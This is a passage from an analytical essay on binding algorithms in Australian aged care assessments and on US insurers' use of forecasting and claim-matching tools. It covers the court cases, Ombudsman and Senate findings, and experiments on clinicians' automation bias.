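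The department told the Senate that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. If that is right, the government made the decision before the year in which Taylor Fry expected the model to run alongside human decision-makers, and so before it could have seen the evidence that was meant to inform the choice.

Assessors learned the details very late. On 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, department officials were exchanging emails marked highly important about how to describe the override. A notice drafted for 31 October, the day before the launch, announced a new edition of the assessment manual. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care, but not to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. The notice presented this as clarification, although the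 talking points for officials due to phone the assessment organisations that day described the circumstances as "now limited".

*End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a public petition, claims that released emails show the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, about the restriction three days before the launch. A petition is weak evidence of what a minister knew. If the claim is true, he had time to delay the restriction, even if the government had made the underlying decision more than a year earlier.

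### Similar people, different packages

The government had a serious reason for wanting less discretion. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the senators that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, about 20% to 25% of the packages assessors approved were at the highest of the four old levels, but in some parts of the country the figure was as high as 60%. Differences in need could explain some of that gap but probably not all of it, and an older person who gets less help because of their postcode has a real grievance.

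Pugh's other evidence is less persuasive. He said that some people had received more funding than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion that had built up unspent in the old packages. But money can also go unspent because people can't find anyone to provide the service, an explanation the government has used itself. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story, reports that Rae blamed an A$1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year mainly on providers' limited capacity.

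A fixed formula gives two people with the same recorded answers the same result, but that result may be wrong, and two assessors may record different answers for the same person. The department could instead have reduced variation by keeping the override, requiring written reasons for each use, and checking the regions or organisations that used it unusually often. That would have left some inconsistency, but it would have dealt directly with a region approving 60% of packages at the top level. A binding score is justified only if this milder remedy would have failed, and the officials' evidence to the Senate doesn't show that.

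### Who answers for the result

Senator David Pocock asked the officials what the delegate is for if the delegate cannot change the algorithm's result. Atkinson replied that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor decides "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. Pugh added that the tool is only as strong as the information people put into it.

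On this account, the assessor is responsible for the answers and the government for the formula. That is partly fair, because assessors meet or speak to the older person, choose which clinical tests to use, and can take up to three hours over a complicated case. If an assessor with this control and knowledge skips a memory test and so misses someone's dementia, no formula could correct the mistake.

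Even accurate answers can produce the wrong level. The rules might give too little weight to a combination of problems, or none to something recorded only in the notes. The assessor may know that the result is wrong but has no control over it. The people who wrote the rules and those who made them binding do have control, but they never meet the patient. The clinicians who Lawton and colleagues feared would become liability sinks can at least reject a recommendation, whereas an Australian delegate formally makes a decision that the law has already fixed.

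The department shares responsibility with assessors for accurate answers. Pugh said that about 24% of assessments took place by telephone, where an assessor can't see how someone gets out of a chair. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying a Guardian report, says that the department did not enforce the quality checks in its contracts with assessment organisations or verify that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. If the tool is only as good as its inputs, as the department says, then checking who enters them was an important part of the department's job.

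The delegate's check is hard to evaluate because the officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged a result. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that, according to training materials, from 29 June 2026 delegates could return a finished assessment to the assessor for correction and would see both the original and revised results. Until then, the software had locked finished assessments, even if someone later found an error.

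The ability to correct mistakes is an improvement, but it doesn't help a conscientious assessor when every answer is true and the level is still too low. The only way to raise the level is then to change a true answer. This might get the patient the right care, but the record would contain a false answer alongside a result that looks sensible. The department, which says it monitors the algorithm's results in order to refine it, would have one fewer sign of a fault. An open override would keep the true answers and record that a professional disagreed with the formula.

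### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies and can recommend changes but not order them. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

The problem was partly legal. Classification decisions must follow methods set out in rules made under the Aged Care Act 2024, and those rules give delegates no authority to substitute their own judgement. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson's conclusion that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework". This finding is damaging because the department had helped to create that framework and assessors relied on the department for instructions. It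 also helps explain why the October 2025 papers present the limits on overriding partly as guidance in a manual, whereas officials later told the Senate that legislation forbade overriding.

Anderson also found no adequate public explanation of how the answers became a result, and called the tool a technological black box. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had failed to comply with two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission. Robodebt was an earlier government scheme that used automation to calculate welfare debts and got many of them wrong. The commission had called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and a body to monitor and audit such decisions. A single department could hardly set up that body by itself,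 but it could have published its own rules before using them.

The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 further assessments from 2024-25, which had informed changes to the classification algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News, he found that official information had given the impression that they concerned the current model, on which there had been no meaningful consultation. Aged Care Guide, an Australian information service, reports evidence to another Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. Anderson's answer helps to reconcile that evidence with the department's figures, because the department had tried out the questions on thousands of people without testing the binding system they would later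 face.

Anderson's main recommendation was that Parliament change the law to let delegates substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. His ten recommendations also covered a broader review of the legislation and the algorithm's rules, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, and stronger auditing. These are all tasks for the government, the department or Parliament, and none depends on assessors using the tool more skilfully.

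The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that critics had objected to this limit from the start, and that some thought it absurd to examine complaints about a tool without examining the tool. An ombudsman's office is well placed to judge whether officials acted lawfully and explained themselves, but it would need a different kind of study, and probably different staff, to judge how much nursing a person with Parkinson's disease requires. Still, Anderson said that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate. Because his investigation grew out of complaints, his finding is evidence that bad results occur but doesn't show how common they are among everyone assessed.

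### What the government changed

The government had made several concessions before the report appeared. In July it announced that assessors could ask the department to reconsider results they thought were wrong. Anderson doubted that this was enough. Only the department can correct a result, even though the assessor knows the person.

On 6 October the department published information about the classification rules, eleven months after it began using them. Anderson welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results. That is a sensible test of disclosure, because a list of the factors in a formula is of limited use to someone who can't enter their own answers and check the resulting level.

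Ten days later the government announced another review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The department only "noted" the recommendation to let delegates substitute a decision, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged that the system's assessments were not always right and promised to consider the report carefully.

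The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, sought to go further and introduced a Senate bill to restore the override. HelloCare (2026) explains that the bill would also require notices to describe how the tool had been used, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. According to the petition, the Senate passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. No stronger source confirms the vote, but the bill had evidently not become law by late October, since Anderson was still asking for the same power.

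A Senate committee was also examining Support at Home as a whole. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the assessment tool alongside long waits, the structure of co-payments and rising prices, and argued that together they were often speeding up older people's decline. The committee was due to report by 24 November 2026, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry* (2026). Head Topics reports that it instead issued an interim report with 19 recommendations and extended its work until November 2027. One recommendation was to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms. Senators from the governing Labor party reserved their position until the final report.

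Senators on the committee argued that the algorithms often underestimate need and create artificial scarcity. The first claim may be true, but evidence of how often it happens is missing. The second needs qualifying, because the average wait depends on how many packages the government releases and how many workers providers can find. On 30 June more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, and more than 6,400 had died in the queue, according to figures from earlier in the year. As in the invented clinic, restoring the override could move a badly ranked patient forward but would not shorten the average wait.

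### Two American formulas in court

Australia could have learned from two American states where formulas had already replaced human judgement about home care. In both, the people affected sued, and the lawsuits exposed faults that the agencies had not disclosed or had not known about.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed people with disabilities in a state home-care programme and used their own judgement to set each person's hours of help. That year, the state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of help a week although their condition had not improved, and nurses told them that the computer had decided.

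Legal Aid of Arkansas represented a group of patients, including Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. Questioning during the litigation revealed that a software company had implemented the algorithm wrongly. Its version did not properly account for diabetes-related problems, and a separate coding error affected people with cerebral palsy. A bedside nurse could not have found either mistake, because she saw only the final number. The state agency, which had bought the software and let it cut people's care, could have checked it against cases worked out by hand.

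In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from applying the algorithm to the patients who had sued, because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. In 2018 the trial judge barred the department from using the method until it had adopted it lawfully. Both rulings were based on how the department had adopted the algorithm, not on the algorithm's errors, so the department could have kept using a faulty algorithm if it had announced it properly.

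The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, came closer to a ruling on the formula itself. Idaho used a budget tool to set how much Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, would spend each year on services for each adult with a developmental disability. When these budgets fell, the state at first refused to reveal how the tool worked, claiming that the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on behalf of the people affected, and the federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula.

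Experts working for the plaintiffs then examined the formula and the data behind it. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its original records because they were incomplete or contained errors, and had fitted the formula to the rest. The remaining records would be a fair sample only if the discarded ones resembled them, and the state had not established that they did. It had also failed to keep testing the tool as costs and people's needs changed.

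In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept earlier budgets in place, because the state's notices had not properly explained the cuts. In 2016, the trial court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process, which protects people against arbitrary government decisions. It ordered the state to repair the system, test it regularly, and give people clearer explanations and more help to appeal. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a replacement.

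| | Arkansas | Idaho | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the formula set | Weekly hours of help | Yearly budget | Funding level and priority |
| Main fault identified | Software errors affecting diabetes and cerebral palsy | Poor data and too little testing | No power to correct results, and rules kept from the public |
| Who found it | Patients' lawyers, by questioning witnesses | Patients' experts, after a court ordered disclosure | Ombudsman, after complaints |
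| What followed | Court barred the method until lawfully adopted | Court ordered repairs and clearer notices | Recommendations and a further review |

The two courts could compel an agency to act, which the Ombudsman can't. They also learned more about particular errors because they had experts or witnesses who could examine the calculation in detail. But each court needed a legal ground, such as a missing notice or an arbitrary result, and a designer can't learn from either ruling how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy should receive.

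### How often the algorithm is wrong

The Australian inquiries revealed much about who decided what that an audit of patients' scores could not have shown. Officials said the government had removed the override through its budget process. The department knew that nobody had asked its consultants whether the system could do without a human decision-maker. It nevertheless told its staff to say that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments, which was true but left out the consultants' main reservation.

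The hundreds of requests for review do not show how often the Australian tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review differ from those who don't, and a review that finds no breach of the rules does not show that the rules suit the person. Hindustan Times describes a better method, which is to assess a large number of people, record the services they receive, and see which levels of service lead to good outcomes for people with different needs. No public evidence shows that anyone has done this for the Australian tool. Its designers instead relied on experts to estimate how much support each set of answers called for.

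According to the same article, each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines them. The errors might compound, particularly if several tests miss the same problem, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. How often the final level is wrong therefore can't be inferred from the number of tests.

A quicker study could provide a rough answer by having experienced assessors examine a random sample of applicants and choose a level for each without seeing the algorithm's result. Two assessors would need to see each person because the government is right that assessors disagree, and their disagreement with the algorithm means little until we know how often they disagree with each other. If the algorithm's level were below both assessors' levels far more often than above both, that would be good evidence that it underestimates need.

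Staff overrides would have supplied some of this evidence as a by-product. Each one would have recorded a case in which a trained person reviewed the result and rejected it, and a cluster around one diagnosis would have shown the department where to look first. By making the score binding, the government also gave up an easy way to find out where the score fails.

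## Court files and investigations on insurers' use of scores

In Australia, the law stops assessors from changing the algorithm's result. But in American health insurance, a doctor working for the insurer signs each refusal on medical grounds and, at least on paper, is free to approve the care instead. Patients suing UnitedHealth and Cigna claim that this freedom meant little in practice. No court has decided whether they are right. Most of the evidence so far consists of the patients' allegations, the companies' own accounts and rulings about what the lawsuits may cover.

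### How a refusal reaches a doctor

Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, puts the number of these decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers at nearly 50 million in 2023, including 3.2 million refusals. Doctors could not read 50 million files, so other staff or software approve the easy cases and doctors review the rest.

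The best-documented example is naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn declarations attached to it describe naviHealth's staff. About 1,500 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, review patients already in a nursing facility, and another 460 clinicians review requests for admission. Both groups may approve care but not refuse it. If they can't establish that a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors.

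That makes 16 reviewers for every doctor. If each reviewer referred one case a day, a doctor working eight hours would have half an hour per case. If each referred four a day, the doctor would have seven and a half minutes. The declarations describe the doctors' eight to twelve weeks of training but don't give the actual number of referrals, which would be a better guide to the quality of the decisions.

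The doctor's decision also depends on other people's earlier work. A coordinator chose the review date, and a reviewer assembled the file. Managers may have given reviewers targets. Even if no doctor earns a bonus for refusing care, the plan has a financial interest, because it receives a set amount for each member and saves money on every day of care it does not cover. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents showing that its medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or refused.

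Saving money is a legitimate aim. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created these plans partly to control costs. Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only for someone who needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can't practically get it elsewhere, so a patient who could safely do the same exercises at home has no right to a covered stay. The lawsuits are about who decides that a patient has reached that point, and on what evidence.

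### What nH Predict forecasts

nH Predict is naviHealth's tool for forecasting how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. It compares the patient with a database of about six million earlier patients, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice-president of clinical operations, swore in her declaration that it also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. These are useful things to know in advance. A family that expects a discharge in two weeks has time to order a shower rail and arrange a carer.

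A forecast based on how long similar patients stayed can differ from how long this patient needs to stay. Suppose ten similar patients need 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 days. The average, 20 days, is a good forecast for the group. But if the insurer stops paying on day 20, five of the ten lose between two and ten days of care that they need, and the average stay drops to 17 days. If the developers then update the model with these shortened stays, the next forecast will be 17 days, and repeating the process will lower it to about 15. The model would be trained on the results of the insurer's own refusals, much as the cost score in Obermeyer's study was trained on data that reflected lower spending on Black patients. Whether nH Predict has this fault depends on why the stays in its database ended.

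HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. This is a press account, and no court has made a finding about it. If it is accurate, the target was very tight. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours, so the company presumably applied the target to an average over many patients. A coordinator with 50 such patients would have a total forecast of 1,000 days and a margin of ten days. One patient staying ten days longer than forecast would use all of it, unless others left early.

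A target like this would give coordinators, who can approve care but can't refuse it, a reason to refer a patient to a doctor around the forecast date when they might otherwise have approved another week. The doctor would then receive a case that a colleague had already marked as doubtful. Even if every doctor read every file conscientiously, refusals would still cluster around the forecast dates, because that is when the cases would arrive.

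### Gene Lokken and the other patients

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, by HEALTH CARE un-covered's account, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that nH Predict had taken the place of doctors' judgement. (The "90% error rate" often quoted for the tool is the patients' figure for refusals reversed on appeal, and nobody obtained it by testing the forecasts.)

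In a proposed answer attached to its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken had a plan from one of its affiliates, that medical records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July 2022, and that it did not cover his care after the refusal. It also confirms that he, or someone acting for him, appealed. It denies all liability. The parties have not yet presented a court with the evidence on whether a forecast contributed to the refusal.

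The dates the same document gives for other patients are more revealing than the formal denials around them. Frank Perry received notice on 10 May 2023 that coverage of his nursing facility would end. He got that decision overturned on 13 May, but a new notice followed on 15 May and he lost both appeals against it. Two days is a short time for a patient's needs to change, although his medical records may show that they did. Carol Clemens had been in her facility for about ten days when she learned, on 28 December 2023, that coverage would end on 2 January. She later went back into hospital.

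Darlene Buckner's case partly supports UnitedHealth. The company refused her admission to a nursing facility on 15 November 2023 and approved it on appeal three days later. But according to Druga, naviHealth had stopped running nH Predict reports for admission requests in May of that year, in which case the tool had no part in the refusal. An incorrect refusal alone does not show that software caused it, because insurers made poor decisions long before they had forecasting software.

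### Why only the contract claims survived

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on matters that federal standards already cover. The patients' claims included unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence through breach of a statute, unfair insurance practices and unfair competition, according to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a law firm's summary. On UnitedHealth's reading of the ruling, resolving claims like these would have required the court to decide whether patients were entitled to more care and whether the clinical decisions were reasonable.

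The two surviving claims are breach of contract and of the duty to deal fairly under a contract. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Tunheim wrote that "the court need only review insurance documents to resolve these claims", as quoted in the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. In June 2025 he confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

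The case therefore concerns an unusually narrow question of responsibility. To win, Lokken's family must prove that UnitedHealth promised a decision made by people and did not provide one. Proving that he needed more rehabilitation would not be enough. The court will not decide whether using nH Predict was negligent or whether its forecasts were any good.

Much will depend on what counts as a doctor's decision. If a signature is enough, UnitedHealth has a strong defence, since it says that a medical director made every refusal. If the doctor must form an independent judgement, the time available, the contents of the file and the reviewers' targets are all evidence of whether the company kept its promise. The second reading seems closer to what an ordinary member would understand, because people who are told that physicians decide on their care expect the physicians to consider it. Tunheim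 has not ruled on this question.

### What UnitedHealth must hand over

UnitedHealth asked to limit the first exchange of documents to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in refusing care in nursing facilities. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who manages this stage of the case, refused because the factual and legal issues were too entangled. The two sides then argued about the details, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which she issued on 9 March, settled most of them.

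| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims for nursing facilities | Policies and training since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals |
| nH Predict | Documents on its design, goals and use, and its developers' names | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on care after hospital and expected savings on it | General figures on revenue and profit |
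| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into AI in these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms |
| Staff | Records on targets, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | – |

UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for its members in July 2019 and argued that earlier documents were irrelevant. Elkins answered that any change in incentives, discipline or refusals when the company introduced the tool bears directly on the patients' claims. A court could infer that managers meant staff to follow the forecasts if new targets came in with the tool and refusals then rose. The patients' argument is much weaker if coordinators worked to the same targets and referred cases at the same rate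 before and after the tool was introduced.

The records on coordinators may prove the most important, because a coordinator can make a refusal much more likely by referring a case, as the example of the 50 patients suggests. UnitedHealth wanted to exclude the measures it used to judge coordinators, arguing that they cannot refuse care. Elkins ordered the company to produce these records as well as those on the doctors.

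The judge did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage. Her order settles only what each side may see. When UnitedHealth objected that the patients were relying on a "faulty premise" about how it used the tool, she said the parties could argue about that later.

UnitedHealth also does not have to reveal the formula. In Idaho, the patients' experts found the faults in a budget tool only after a court forced the state to disclose how it worked. Elkins saw no need for disclosure here, because a contract claim about who made the decision does not depend on how the forecast was calculated. This reading of the claim is sensible, but it means the patients could win without ever learning whether nH Predict's forecasts were accurate.

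### The defence that the tool is a guide

UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool" and says its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Coordinators use it to plan discharges and to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies, though they can choose other dates. The company also stresses that Medicare requires regular assessments, so someone has to choose review dates with or without a forecast.

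This defence is plausible, but UnitedHealth's lawyers claim more than their own witness does. They cite Druga's declaration to support their claim that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse admission to a facility. Druga swore that, from 2019 until naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023, reviewers routinely ran an nH Predict report when they referred an admission request to a medical director. She did not swear that the doctors ignored the reports, though they may have. The patients' lawyers can fairly ask why the company had its staff produce a forecast just as a doctor was about to decide.

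The review dates raise a similar difficulty. Coordinators can keep a suggested date without much thought, as people often do with defaults. If the tool suggests day 17, somebody checks on day 17 whether the patient still qualifies, and a refusal becomes possible then. Even if UnitedHealth is right that no doctor relied on a forecast, the forecast could still have influenced when patients lost their coverage.

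### The argument about damages

By August 2026 the two sides were arguing about the patients' financial loss. Patients who sue for breach of contract usually have to show a loss, which is difficult when their cover may have cost them nothing. The patients' complaint lists Glennette Kell's monthly premium as $130, but UnitedHealth says her plan had no premium. According to UnitedHealth, the patients' lawyers said in April that they were considering another measure of loss. Under this theory, the company's yearly bids to Medicare overstated how much care its members would use, and the government therefore approved rates that were too high.

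UnitedHealth calls the theory baseless. On 10 August it asked for permission to add a defence, the filed rate doctrine, which would stop the patients from claiming damages based on the difference between the rate a regulator approved and the rate it might otherwise have approved. This defence does not depend on whether doctors made the decisions. The patients oppose the request.

When UnitedHealth filed that motion, neither side had deposed a witness or submitted an expert report. The patients' deadline for asking the court to let them represent everyone affected was almost six months away, and the trial was more than 18 months away, in 2028 at the earliest. Frank Perry, Carol Clemens and William Hull were suing in their own names when Tunheim ruled in February 2025. By August 2026, their estates or executors had taken over all three claims. A lawsuit this slow may bring compensation and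 change what insurers do, but it can't get patients more rehabilitation when they need it.

### Humana and the Senate subcommittee

naviHealth also works for other insurers. Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage company, used nH Predict too and now faces a class action on nearly identical facts, as HEALTH CARE un-covered reports. Humana did not design the tool, and since 2020 its supplier has belonged to a competitor. That puts it further from any fault in the forecasts, but no further from its own choices about how to use them. Comparing the two companies could also be informative. If refusals clustered around the forecast dates at one insurer but not at the other, the likely cause would be the way managers used the tool.

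In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS. The staff found that the share of prior authorisation requests UnitedHealth refused for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Elkins cited this increase when she ordered UnitedHealth to produce older documents, and said it came after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

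The increase in refusals is documented, but its cause has not been established. The first of the two years was also the first year of the pandemic, when insurers relaxed some of their checks, so the starting figure may be unusually low. The figures also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where Druga swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict. UnitedHealth adds that the Senate staff looked at several other tools, including one that approved requests automatically and a proposed one for flagging refusals that patients were likely to appeal. However, the whole increase occurred in years when reviewers routinely ran an nH Predict report before a doctor considered a request for a nursing facility. Showing what nH Predict contributed would require comparing refusals for nursing facilities alone before and after July 2019. The documents that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth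 to produce may make that possible.

### Cigna's batches

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks bills for certain tests and treatments. Software compares the codes on each bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2023 that bills whose codes didn't match went in batches to Cigna's doctors, who could refuse a whole batch without opening any patient's file. It said the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The patients' lawsuit puts the rate at about one claim a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

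At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. If doctors spent five minutes on each one, they would need 25,000 hours, which is about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. Reading every file would therefore have cost Cigna a great deal. The average is the time a doctor spent approving a batch divided by the number of claims in it, so it doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

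Cigna replied that PxDx checks the codes for common, low-cost procedures against published policies and helps doctors get paid faster. It added that the check takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. The timing does differ from Lokken's case, since the patient has already had the test and the harm is an unexpected bill. But a patient who has had to pay for one test may put off the next, and that delay won't appear in Cigna's records as a refusal.

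Cigna's explanation also raises a problem whether or not the refusals need medical judgement. If a mismatch between two codes is enough to refuse a claim, no medical judgement is needed, and presenting the refusal as a doctor's decision misleads patients. If medical judgement is needed, a doctor can't exercise it on a whole batch at once. In both cases, the people who wrote the lists largely decided which claims were refused, and a diagnosis they wrongly left off would lead to the same mistaken refusal for every patient who had it.

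The patients' case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is before a federal court in California, which let part of it go ahead in 2025. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports for the legal news service Law360 that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked to represent a class of 3 million people. The request proves nothing about how Cigna's doctors worked, but it shows how a lack of individual review can count against an insurer. Courts allow class actions when many people have essentially the same complaint, and the less attention a doctor paid to each claim, the easier it is to argue that the claims are all alike.

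### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorisation only rarely. HEALTH CARE un-covered puts the number of decisions in 2023 at fewer than 400,000, or about one for every hundred people covered. In January 2026 the government began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the pilot covers 13 services the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections for back pain. Medicare refused Keith Magnuson's injection three times under this pilot.

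In the pilot, private technology companies use AI to help screen the requests. Under the terms published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. The companies receive a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so the payment rewards the clinician's employer for refusals.

Suppose a company's share of the savings is 10% and an injection costs $1,000. The company earns nothing if the clinician approves the request, but it earns $100 if the clinician refuses and the patient gives up, whether or not the patient needed the injection. The quality adjustments could outweigh this incentive if auditors checked enough refusals, particularly those where the patient never asked again, which a review of only disputed refusals would miss.

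The rule about clinicians also does nothing about delays that happen without a refusal. Having to request approval can itself delay treatment, and the clinician's signature protects patients only at a later stage. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had for several years driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. As Tahir tells it, Curry arrived in February to learn that he now needed approval first. He had the injection about a month later, after ten hours on the road in total. His clinic then wanted him to return a third time to fill in a form, and he hasn't gone.

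Two patients' experiences cannot show how often the pilot delays care, and an approval rate can easily mislead. Suppose 100 patients apply, 70 are approved at the first attempt, and the other 30 are approved at the second. An official could truthfully report that 100% of patients were eventually approved, that 77% of the 130 requests succeeded, or that 70% of patients succeeded at the first attempt. Curry would probably count as a success in all three figures.

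A better measure would run from the day a doctor first recommends the treatment to the day the patient receives it, and would include patients who never receive it. CMS and the companies know when each request arrived and when it was decided, and Medicare's payment records show who was treated. Clinics would have to supply the date of the recommendation. Taking the same measure for these services in neighbouring states outside the pilot would help separate WISeR's effect from ordinary waiting times.

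### What a required signature has secured

The clearest benefit of requiring a doctor's signature so far has been legal. The *Lokken* case is continuing because UnitedHealth told its members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. If UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that software would determine members' length of stay, the patients would have had no such promise to enforce. The rule that only doctors may refuse care also takes that power away from almost 2,000 naviHealth reviewers, who may be under more pressure to meet targets than the doctors are.

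Requiring a clinician's involvement in refusals has not ensured that a doctor carefully considers each case. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors signed refusals without reading the files. The evidence on naviHealth is less damning, because its doctors may well read every file they receive, but they don't control which patients' files reach them or when. WISeR requires a clinician's involvement only once someone proposes to refuse, and by then the patient may already have waited weeks.

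An insurer could show that its doctors really decide by publishing how often they approve the cases that reviewers refer to them. A very low rate would be ambiguous, because the reviewers might be referring only hopeless cases. A blind second review of a random sample of files, like the one that would test the Australian tool, could settle the question. If the second doctors approved many of the patients whom the first doctors had refused, the first doctors' signatures would be adding little scrutiny.

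The signing doctor's responsibility depends on what the doctor could know. A naviHealth medical director who carefully reads a file has no obvious way to tell that it arrived that day because of a target, and the managers who set the target are better placed to answer for its effects. But a doctor who signs refusals for a batch of claims without opening a file knows that nobody has read the files, even if managers designed the system and made it hard to work any other way.

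## Experiments and trials on how clinicians use scores

UnitedHealth's documents may show what its doctors read before they refused care, but not how the same doctors would have decided without a forecast. Researchers can answer that sort of question with experiments in which they give clinicians cases whose correct answers the researchers know, control what the software displays, and count the clinicians' mistakes.

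Researchers isolate automation bias by planting wrong outputs. In ordinary practice, a doctor may miss pneumonia because the case was hard or the doctor was tired. If two similar groups of doctors read the same cases and only one group sees an incorrect suggestion, the difference between their results measures how far the suggestion misled them. However, experimenters usually plant many more errors than a marketable product would make, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases to observe a few mistakes. The doctors also know that no patient depends on their answers. These experiments are therefore better evidence that over-reliance happens, and of what increases or reduces it, than of how many patients it harms.

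### Wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
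|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

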